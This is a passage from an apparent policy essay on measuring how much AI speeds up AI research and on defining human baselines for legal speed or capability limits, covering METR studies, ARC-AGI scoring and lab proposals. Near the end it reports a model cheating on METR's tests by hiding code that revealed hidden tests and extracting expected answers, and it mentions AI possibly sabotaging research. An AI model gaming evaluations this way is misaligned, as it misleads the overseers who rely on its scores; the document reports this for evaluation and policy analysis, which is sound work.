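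Once AI is fast, making it faster speeds up research very little. In the example, going from 50 times to 500 times human speed raises the multiplier from 4.6 to just under 5, while extending the fiftyfold speed from 80% of the work to 90% raises it to about 8.5. A limit on how fast AI may run would therefore do little to slow research unless it was very tight. A regulator would learn more from the share of the work that still waits for people, or for experiments that take a fixed time.

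The formula leaves out shortages as well as any reorganisation of the work. A laboratory that could write code with almost no effort might still run out of chips for testing its ideas.

### What the studies found

The largest published number comes from an Anthropic test in which a model has to speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model achieved a 52-fold speed-up, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

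The 52 and the human's 4 both compare the finished code with the original code, so the model's result is 13 times the human's, not 52 times. Even 13 is a proper performance multiple only if the person and the model had the same time or budget, and a person with a week would presumably get beyond fourfold. The original code also had a lot of room for improvement. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains a commercial model, so the same skill would gain less there.

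If work like this took up 10% of a laboratory's research time and became 52 times faster, the progress multiplier would be about 1.1. This helps explain why Anthropic reported the 52-fold result in June 2026 but found no sustained doubling of its research pace that September. The September finding is the company's own judgement, but it is more relevant to the company's threshold than the June result.

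METR has run the most careful experiments on how AI changes the speed of real work, though its subjects were programmers rather than AI researchers. In its 2025 trial, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it, a speed multiple of about 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by about 20%.

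METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR suspected that the true savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most.

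These trials show that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to distrust surveys in which researchers estimate their own speedup. The trials don't establish how useful the models of late 2026 are.

Faster coding may also not bring a matching increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). The formula above gives this result, up to 2.8 times the activity but 1.3 times the releases, if coding is about 36% of the work behind a release and nothing else gets faster. Another possible explanation is that developers wrote more code that nobody needed. In any case, a regulator who counted lines of code or code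 changes would greatly overestimate the acceleration.

### The laboratory without AI

Nobody can observe what a laboratory would achieve at the same moment without AI, so the companies compare its pace with earlier years instead.

The trouble with a historical baseline is that other things change as well. Let B be the factor by which a laboratory's pace would have changed since the baseline year without any help from AI. Then

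observed acceleration = M × B

Suppose a company finds that its research advances twice as fast as in 2024. If extra staff and chips would have made it 1.6 times as fast without AI, then AI has contributed a factor of 1.25. But if the easy discoveries are gone and research would have slowed to 0.8 times its 2024 pace without AI, then AI has contributed a factor of 2.5. The company's records would be identical in both cases, but it would be well below Anthropic's threshold in the first and above it in the second.

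OpenAI's comparison with 2024 doesn't fully avoid this problem. It mainly requires measuring how long progress takes, but the model must be "causing" the improvement, so OpenAI would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of its spending. A rule that ignored causes would be easier to apply. It also has some merit, because if the worry is that people can't keep up with new systems, it hardly matters whether AI or money made them arrive so quickly.

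Such a rule would still need a measure of progress, and the existing ones are poor. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* cites an Epoch AI estimate of how quickly better algorithms improve the efficiency of pre-training, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range. If a laboratory measured 4.5 months today, it couldn't tell whether its pace had tripled or hadn't changed. Epoch AI's own researchers have called the evidence "pretty shoddy", and progress from post-training is even harder to measure.

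A company could try to measure how much AI speeds up its research by taking AI away from randomly chosen teams. This would work for small tasks, as it did for METR, but teams in a laboratory share code, chips and ideas, so a team without AI would still use tools that AI had helped to build. The team would also be out of practice at working without AI. It would probably be slower than a team that had never had AI, which would make the benefit of AI look larger than it is. Few companies would keep a large group from using AI for the months it takes to build a new model.

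Shared measurements would at least make companies' claims comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international standards for such measurements, along with human oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). The company says that "fully autonomous" self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI did not want the standards to become a licensing system.

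### Limiting what goes into research

If nobody can measure the multiplier well, a government can limit the inputs to research instead. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, proposed several ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group spent less than a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

The simplest proposed option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computation to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. They could still prepare data beforehand, and their human staff could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

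A longer-lasting version would reserve, for example, 70% of computation for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors often can't tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its products would reveal its discoveries to competitors. The authors assume that some of the safety work would still improve capabilities, by as much as spending another 5% of computation on capabilities would.

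A company could evade the rule by having a customer generate training data and send it back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from their customers. Auditors with wide access inside the companies would check compliance.

These percentages limit only the share of computation used for research, so the pace of research can still rise. Suppose that research used half of a company's computation before the rule and a tenth afterwards. If the company's total computation doubled every year, research would have as much as before in a little over two years. Better algorithms would restore the old pace of research sooner. The AI Futures Project recommends adjusting the percentages in response to tests of what models can do, so the regulator would still need a measure of progress, though a rough one might be enough.

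Another option is to let companies use AI in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could build a much better model and sell it during those nine months, but its own researchers couldn't use it to develop the next one until they had passed. The rule would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or shape the next model to suit itself.

People who disagree about the danger could still agree on the nine-month rule, because having to use an older model slows a company down only a little if AI hardly speeds up research, but a great deal if AI speeds it up enormously. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, which the authors think is feasible after some trial and error.

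The fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of avoiding disaster would be about 0.99^51, or 60%. The authors accept that this is enormously dangerous by the standards of aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They still prefer a risk limit in principle, because it would reward a company for choosing safer methods as well as for slowing down. However, the estimates would rest largely on the assessors' own judgment, so a hostile government could use the limit against a company it disliked, whereas the compute percentages would apply to every company equally.

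These limits would need a starting point. The authors are confident that strict limits would be justified once companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI. This trigger is relative to humans but doesn't use a multiple, and its advantage is that it depends on what a company would choose instead of how a test-taker scores. But no company will have to make that choice, so the regulator would have to guess the answer. The group's median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030.

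American limits would also lose their purpose if Chinese companies overtook the American ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies now learn so much from American models.

### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes a three-step plan. He restates the steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. None of them includes a numerical limit on pace.

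The second essay, published on 30 November, does contain a measurable limit. As one of five principles for legislation, Amodei proposes that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. He calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

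A wait puts a rough limit on how fast models can follow one another, assuming that each new model must help build the next and that building takes no time. A 60-day wait would then allow about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. OpenAI's example implies that a generation took about 140 days in 2024, so the loop could run at up to 2.3 times the 2024 pace with a 60-day wait, or 1.6 times with a 90-day wait. Both are well below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. Anthropic's 14 days would allow up to ten times the 2024 pace.

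Training also takes time, so each cycle would take longer than this. The wait slows the feedback from one model to the next but doesn't cap overall progress, because older models and human researchers could keep working during it and nothing limits how much better each generation may be. A regulator could enforce the wait with access to the company's records of when it finished each model and how it used it, and would not need to estimate what the company could have done without AI.

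Amodei's fifth principle would let the government block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed certain levels without matching improvements in safeguards. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if its safety or security work fell short by January. Casar replied that slowing down wasn't enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

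### Ceilings on ability

OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Each time a company's models reached a new threshold, the company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would have to show that people could still monitor the models.

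The proposal favours perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", but predicting text is not the same as reasoning about it. The proposal contains no limit such as twice human intelligence, and it includes no human perplexity for comparison.

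OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which reports his comments, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. Missing the gains from reasoning is a serious weakness for a safety threshold, given how much reasoning training improved o1.

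The most ambitious plan limits both how fast AI advances and how capable it may become. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They forbid runaway automation of AI research and make companies publish their research methods. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on making more powerful ones safe.

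Plan A would return research to roughly its historical pace but doesn't specify a number. The only explicit multiple it sets is for economic growth, which each country would hold to one doubling a year by limiting computation. AIs at the human-level ceiling could think 100 times faster than people, and there could be billions of them.

| Rule or proposal | What it limits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Pace of research | 5 times the pace of 2024 |
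| Anthropic's threshold | Pace of research | 2 times the earlier pace |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Pace of research | None ("substantially") |
| AI Futures Project, compute minimums | Input: computation for research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety |
| AI Futures Project, older models only | Input: AI used in research | At least 9 months old |
| AI Futures Project, risk limit | Estimated risk | For example, 1% a month |
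| Amodei's waiting period | Input: newest model's help with its successor | 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI's standards | Ability | None |
| Plan A | Ability, pace and economic growth | Top human level; one economic doubling a year |

Plan A argues against an indefinite slowdown. Treaties collapse, and Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's estimate that about 1.5% of the world's AI chips could stay hidden from inspectors. A secret project using those chips might need more than a decade to produce a dangerous system. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a small laboratory could do what only a huge data centre can do now. The team puts the chance that governments adopt something like the plan at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if they did, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

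## The human side of the ratio: whose performance, under what conditions

OpenAI can take the baseline for its fivefold threshold from its own 2024 records. Most other comparisons with humans need people to do the task, and the result depends heavily on who they are and how the testers treat them. Kwa and colleagues report that a programmer who maintained one of METR's software projects fixed a fault in it in 5 minutes, while a skilled contractor who had never seen the project took 81 minutes to fix the same fault equally well.

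An AI system that made the repair in 5 minutes would be as fast as the first person and 16 times as fast as the second. Under a limit of ten times human speed, whether it was legal would depend on which person the law used as the baseline.

### An average person or the best of a panel

For specialist work, there may be no multiple to calculate if the AI is compared with a typical adult, who can't write code for a graphics chip, for example. Comparing it with a typical professional gives a usable number, and comparing it with the world's best specialist gives a lower one. A team may be faster still if its members can divide the work, which would lower the multiple further.

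Even on a test that needs no special knowledge, "human level" can have several values. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tried candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Their occupation, education in mathematics and experience with puzzles had no clear effect on their performance.

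These sessions produced at least four human scores:

| What the testers counted | Human score |
|---|---|
| All attempts, including those at puzzles they later dropped | 62% |
| Attempts at individual test grids, after selection | 66% |
| Attempts grouped by puzzle, after selection | 75% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |

An AI system that scored 70% would exceed people by the second measure and fall short of them by the third. A competition based on the puzzles offered its grand prize for a score of 85%, which is above every average in the table but well below the panel's 100%.

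The score of 100% partly results from how the team chose the puzzles. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the team kept it only if at least two people solved some or all of it within two attempts. *ARCANA* (2026), which describes a test of reasoning by analogy, kept its hardest tasks. People averaged 69% on the test, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One of the remaining tasks relied on Kepler's second law, a rule about how planets move, which only one of six participants knew. The average would have been about 58% if the markers had not forgiven typing errors.

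The puzzles' predecessor, ARC-AGI-1, shows how loosely people use the phrase "human baseline". Chollet and colleagues write that a preview of OpenAI's o3 passed the "nominal human baseline" in late 2024 with a score of 88%. But according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who had tried a similar set of hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every one. Two people are too few to represent humanity, but a larger study, *H-ARC* (2024), found similar results. About ten people recruited online tried each public puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

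A panel's score rises with its size even if nobody in it gets any better. Suppose that each person has a 66% chance of solving any puzzle, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member of a panel of n people solves it is

1 − 0.34^n

This gives 66% for one person, 88% for two, 96% for three and 99.5% for five. In practice the score rises more slowly because some puzzles are hard for everyone, but a legislator could still change the human score a lot by changing the size of the panel. A fair comparison would also give the AI system as many attempts as the panel had.

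A rule for systems that "exceed" a panel with a perfect score would never apply, because no system can score more than 100%. A ban on exceeding the average person could apply to a system that many ordinary people still beat. The panel is the better comparison if the worry is that nobody will be able to understand or correct what AI does, since one person who can is enough to raise the alarm. If the worry is about jobs, a typical worker in the occupation makes more sense.

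### How much time people get

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, is the best-known case in which whether humans or AI did better depended on the time limit. It consists of seven AI research engineering tasks, such as making a training program run faster without changing what it does, or repairing a deliberately damaged language model. METR designed each task to take an expert about eight hours.

According to the summary in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), the best AI systems scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. The performance multiple therefore fell from 4 to 0.5, an eightfold difference that came entirely from the time allowed.

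People start slowly, which may explain part of this. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts at METR's tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or finding out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they once knew. Performance under a short time limit therefore mostly reflects this preparation, and people need a longer limit to use what they have learned.

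Newer systems have improved a great deal on RE-Bench. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page gives pass rates calculated from METR's records:

| System | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Under the scoring that Kwa and colleagues describe, a system passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The best system of early 2026 therefore matched what an expert does in a full working day almost every time. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its chart on the same day as Opus 4.6, passed only 25% of the time. The figures for single systems call for some caution, since Kwa and colleagues had reported 40% for o3.

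However, a pass rate can't replace the comparison from 2024. Like the win rate in GDPval, it doesn't show how large the lead is. It also doesn't show whether a person with 32 hours would still win. Lawmakers applying a performance multiple would need the actual scores at a stated time limit. They would also have to justify the limit, because a company that wanted to stay below the threshold would argue for a long one.

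### How METR times people

METR's time horizons depend on how long each task takes a person, and it gets most of these times by paying professionals to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *Think Fast* (2026) counts 563 attempts by 140 people for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's longer tasks.

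The professionals receive the same instructions as the AI and work in the same software environment. METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating and discards attempts in which they used forbidden AI tools. It pays them a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing the task faster than others. For tasks that take only seconds, METR times its own staff with a special web page, because its usual equipment can add tens of seconds.

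METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two people means multiplying their times and taking the square root. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Human times tend to include a few very long ones, which affect the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better.

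METR leaves out people who fail, which matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues explain that using the failures properly would require many more attempts at every task, enough to work out how the chance of success grows with time. They also think many people failed for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI system, such as boredom, an interruption or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme contributed to such failures, because someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to an easier one.

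Leaving out the failures makes people look faster than they are. Suppose three professionals try a task. One finishes in 4 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours each. METR would rate this as a 4-hour task, although the three worked 20 hours in total to produce one success. An AI system that always does the task in 20 minutes has a speed multiple of 12 on METR's rating and 60 if the human failures count. A law that counts an AI system's failures against it, as the calculation with repeated attempts does, should treat human failures the same way.

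Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this bias makes AI systems look less capable than they are. They expect it to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded. If a law limited time horizon or speed, the bias would favour the developer.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the people themselves, using the same curve as for AI, and got about an hour and a half. One might expect about eight hours, since METR paid for up to that much work on a task, and they consider their figure artificially low because people had an incentive to give up. In January 2026, METR (2026) put o3's horizon at about two hours and Claude Opus 4.5's at a little over five. If a law forbade any system with a longer horizon than a human professional, both models would be illegal if the human horizon was an hour and a half, and neither would be if it was eight hours.

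None of these studies varied the pay, so nobody knows how much of the gap better incentives would close. A flat hourly rate would remove the reason to give up early, but also the reason to hurry.

### Newcomers and people who know the job

The contractor who took 81 minutes was not unusual. On the tasks that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's own software project, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. In one case, a maintainer did a job properly in 20 minutes, while a contractor took 113 minutes and produced work that METR couldn't use without changes. The contractors often had to learn which tools the project used before they could start.

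The AI systems that Kwa and colleagues tested did about as well on these tasks as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. For example, a maintainer took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but AI systems from 2024 failed at this in about 30 attempts. Newer systems may succeed.

METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and says its times are probably too long for an expert doing familiar work. But METR's professionals are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the times.

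A company deciding whether to replace its staff would compare AI with people who know the job. For a law, qualified people who are new to the task are probably a better baseline, even though they are slower. Any testing body can hire such newcomers, and another body can repeat the test with different ones. Experienced people are harder to recruit, because very few people maintain any particular piece of software and they usually work for the company that owns it. But the law would have to specify newcomers, because an AI that outperforms a newcomer by a factor of 16 may have no advantage over the person who normally does the work.

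### Tasks that nobody has timed

Long tasks matter most for advanced systems but have the weakest human data. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before, and the other 26 relied on estimates.

METR doesn't explain the shortage, but Kwa and colleagues describe several obstacles. Someone has to work on a single task for a day or longer, and more than half of such attempts may fail. Realistic long tasks also tend to have complicated success criteria, so an expert has to mark the results by hand.

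A regulator could afford this. Kwa and colleagues value an engineer's time at about $144 an hour, based on a salary at Google. At that rate, an eight-hour attempt costs about $1,150. If half the attempts fail, getting three successes takes six attempts and costs about $6,900 per task, or about $180,000 for all 26 tasks. A task that takes a month of work, which METR counts as 167 hours, would cost about $24,000 per attempt. Finding enough qualified people with a month to spare would probably be harder than paying them, and the AI company might release its next model before they finished.

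When METR has no measured times for a task, it relies on forecasts by experts, including the person who wrote the task, or on the time someone took in an informal trial. Kwa and colleagues checked some of these estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. METR's professionals needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four problems that the original reviewers had expected to take less than 15 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, about eight times the 4 minutes or so implied by the reviewers' category. On two longer problems, both people finished within the predicted range of one to four hours. Familiarity may explain part of the difference on the short problems, since the reviewers had in mind an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the software.

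For very long tasks, even a careful estimate of human working time may not show whether an AI system exceeds a legal speed limit. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. It thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At 40 working hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, so the AI was between 6 and 49 times as fast. A limit of ten times human speed falls inside this range, and further testing of the AI system would not settle whether it exceeded the limit. If the law counted calendar time, including nights and weekends, the range would be 24 to 204. Epoch AI adds that the original program may have been in the model's training data, in which case the engineer and the AI were not doing quite the same task.

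### People who already use AI

Most programmers now use AI, so anyone setting a human baseline must decide whether to allow it. METR forbids it on HCAST but allowed it on RE-Bench, so the human experts in the RE-Bench comparison could have used the AI available in 2024.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir et al., 2026) measured how long people take to reproduce the results of research papers. People without AI took about twice as long as people with it. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI were unfinished at the time limit. Including AI help in the human baseline would therefore roughly halve the speed multiple.

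It will also keep changing. If the baseline means people working with the tools of the day, it improves whenever AI does. Suppose an expert gives the whole task to the same AI system that the law is testing, and then checks the result. If A is the time the AI takes and C the time for checking, the speed multiple is at most

(A + C) ÷ A = 1 + C ÷ A

In the earlier example, the AI takes 20 minutes for a successful attempt, and checking the result takes an hour. An expert using the AI therefore needs 80 minutes, so the AI's speed multiple is 4 against the aided expert and 24 against the unaided expert, who needs 8 hours. If a later version of the system takes 5 minutes and checking still takes an hour, the multiples rise to 13 against the aided expert and 96 against the unaided one.

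This moving baseline would be a fairly good measure of how far AI has outpaced the people who check it, but a poor measure of what AI can do compared with people. Under a limit of ten, the system could not finish a task in less than a ninth of the time that checking takes. Supporters of speed limits might prefer this baseline to a comparison with unaided work, but they would have to specify it in the law, because few readers would guess it from "ten times human".

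A limit on ability needs a fixed human baseline, such as OpenAI's, which is set at 2024. Keeping the baseline fixed is hard when it depends on timing people on tasks, because a regulator in 2030 can't hire the professionals of 2024 to try a new task. Reusing only the old tasks would keep the human times valid, but developers could train their systems on those tasks. METR also changed the human times for 26 of its tasks in its January 2026 revision, so a law that refers to a task collection like METR's has to name the version.

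A regulator could instead fix the conditions and keep testing new people without AI. This would work for some years, but as people got out of practice at working without AI, the multiple would rise even if AI didn't improve. Many people might also refuse to work without it, as the developers in METR's study did for some of their tasks. The law would also have to define AI help, now that search engines and code editors include it.

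Records of who had AI help can easily be wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares groups of people who answer questions with and without AI assistance and decides each answer by a vote. Some older human answers had no label for AI help, so the software counted them as unassisted. On one set of questions, this gave the unassisted group about seven votes per question and the assisted groups about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the unassisted group appeared to do better, which reversed the apparent effect of AI help.

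The researchers found another error in how people entered their answers. People without AI typed theirs freely, and on one set of questions the software discarded 26% of their answers for using the wrong format. One of the AI-assisted groups used a form that prevented such mistakes and lost less than 0.1%. This difference accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage. The researchers caught both errors by looking at their own data, which is an argument for giving a regulator the individual human results as well as the average.

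### What a statute would have to state

The choices differ in how much they can change a multiple:

| Choice | Evidence or example | Largest change in the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt or a panel | ARC-AGI-2: 66% or 100% | 1.5-fold |
| With or without AI help | Reproducing research: about half the time with AI | 2-fold |
| Counting or ignoring failures | Three professionals: 20 hours or 4 | 5-fold |
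| Time allowed | RE-Bench: AI scores 4 times or 0.5 times the human result | 8-fold |
| Estimated or measured times | Short programming problems: about 4 minutes or 33 | 8-fold |
| Knowledge of the job | METR's software: 5 minutes or 81 | 16-fold |

Several of these can apply at once. If a company tested its system against maintainers who used AI, and a critic tested it against newcomers who didn't, their results could easily differ by a factor of 30. Arguing over whether the limit should be five or ten would be pointless until the law defined the baseline.

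If the human results are too slow, the multiple is larger and the law covers more systems. That error is reasonable for a trigger, but a cap with criminal penalties can't be based on estimates such as "2 to 17 weeks".

Researchers have written reporting rules that a legislator could adapt. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting AI tests, lists a 2025 paper that offers recommendations and a checklist for rigorous and transparent human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers must also describe the resources participants could use, give statistics for human performance, and report any differences between the human and AI tests. A developer without a human baseline must explain why a comparison would not be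 appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of reference.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria, which did not exist when the reports were written, and found noticeable gaps. It suggests that developers could improve a good deal just by copying each other's best practices, which is encouraging. But disclosure alone wouldn't be enough for a legal limit, because two companies could each describe their baseline perfectly and still use different ones.

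A usable law would therefore have to fix, for each kind of task:

- the people: their occupation, experience and number, how the testers find them, and whether they work alone or as a team
- the score that represents them, such as the median, the best result or a panel of a stated size
- their knowledge of the particular task before they start
- the time limit, and whether it counts working hours or calendar time
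- the tools they may use, with a clear rule on AI
- their pay, including any bonus for speed or success
- the treatment of people who fail, give up or run out of time
- the share of human times that may be estimates, and the margin of error
- the version of the tasks and the date of the human results.

For example, a law could define the human time for a task as the median working time of 20 professionals. Each would have at least three years' experience in the field and would not have seen the task before. They would have up to 40 hours to finish it without AI tools. The law could count anyone who didn't finish as slower than everyone who did.

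The median has the practical advantage that it can be calculated even when some people don't finish. If 14 of the 20 finish, the median is the same whether the other six would have needed 50 hours or 500. It can't be calculated if fewer than half finish, which METR's experience suggests would happen often on long tasks. The law could then treat the human time as the full 40 hours. An AI system that did the task in 3 hours would have a multiple of at least 13, enough to show that it had passed a limit of ten. If the system took 5 hours, the same data would show only a multiple of at least 8, and the regulator would have to pay for a longer test.

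Someone other than the developer should run the human test. A company that wants a low multiple can hire people who know the task, pay them well and give them plenty of time, all of which look like good research practice. The same company might prefer slower people when advertising its system as superhuman. An independent body could use one set of human results for every developer, which would be cheaper than having each company collect its own and would at least make the multiples comparable.

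## The AI side of the ratio: why one system gets several scores

Even if a law fully specified the human baseline, an AI system would still not have a single score. In June 2026, METR's estimates of one OpenAI model's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, all based on the same human times.

If the trigger were 24 hours, for example, a developer would have to report any system with a 50% time horizon of at least 24 hours.

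### From test runs to a time horizon

METR first connects the model to a harness and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, so that trivial faults don't affect the result. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs, with a limit on time and tokens. METR uses both software and staff to find runs in which the model cheated, and reviewers rescore those runs. METR says the process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

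The next step relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time for each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as much as going from 10 hours to 20. On METR's fitted curve, each doubling of the human time divides the odds of success by 2^β, where β is the steepness of the curve. The odds are even at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon.

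METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two values imply that β is about 0.81. Extending the same curve gives the last two rows below.

| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | About 9 minutes |
| 99% | About 30 seconds |

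METR doesn't report time horizons at a 99% success rate. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a regulator who cares about reliable performance can't rely on the 50% figure alone. If a system's success rate fell with task length the way GPT-5's does, and its 50% horizon were 24 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 4.4 hours. If the law said "24 hours" without a success rate, the developer would choose the 80% figure, which is below the threshold, and report nothing.

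METR also gives a 95% confidence interval for each horizon. It draws tasks and runs at random from the results, allowing repeats, and refits the curve. It does this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The upper end is nearly five times the lower end, although this model was well within the range that METR's tasks can measure.

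The interval doesn't account for changes in the test or mistakes in the method. When METR moved to a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old intervals. In March it corrected an error in the fitting that had affected its results. Either revision could have moved a model across a nearby legal threshold without the developer changing the model.

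### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

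| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Sol would fall below the 24-hour trigger in the first row and above it in the other two. Agreeing to use the first row wouldn't settle whether Sol crosses the trigger, because that row's interval includes 24 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

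METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether a system did the job but is less convincing for a safety law. A model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that a regulator would want to know about, yet this scoring lowers its horizon. A developer who wanted to stay under the trigger would benefit from a model that cheats a lot. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids this problem, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most near 24 hours. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats.

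METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This was an expert judgement based on other test scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not a direct result of the time-horizon test.

### When the test runs out of hard tasks

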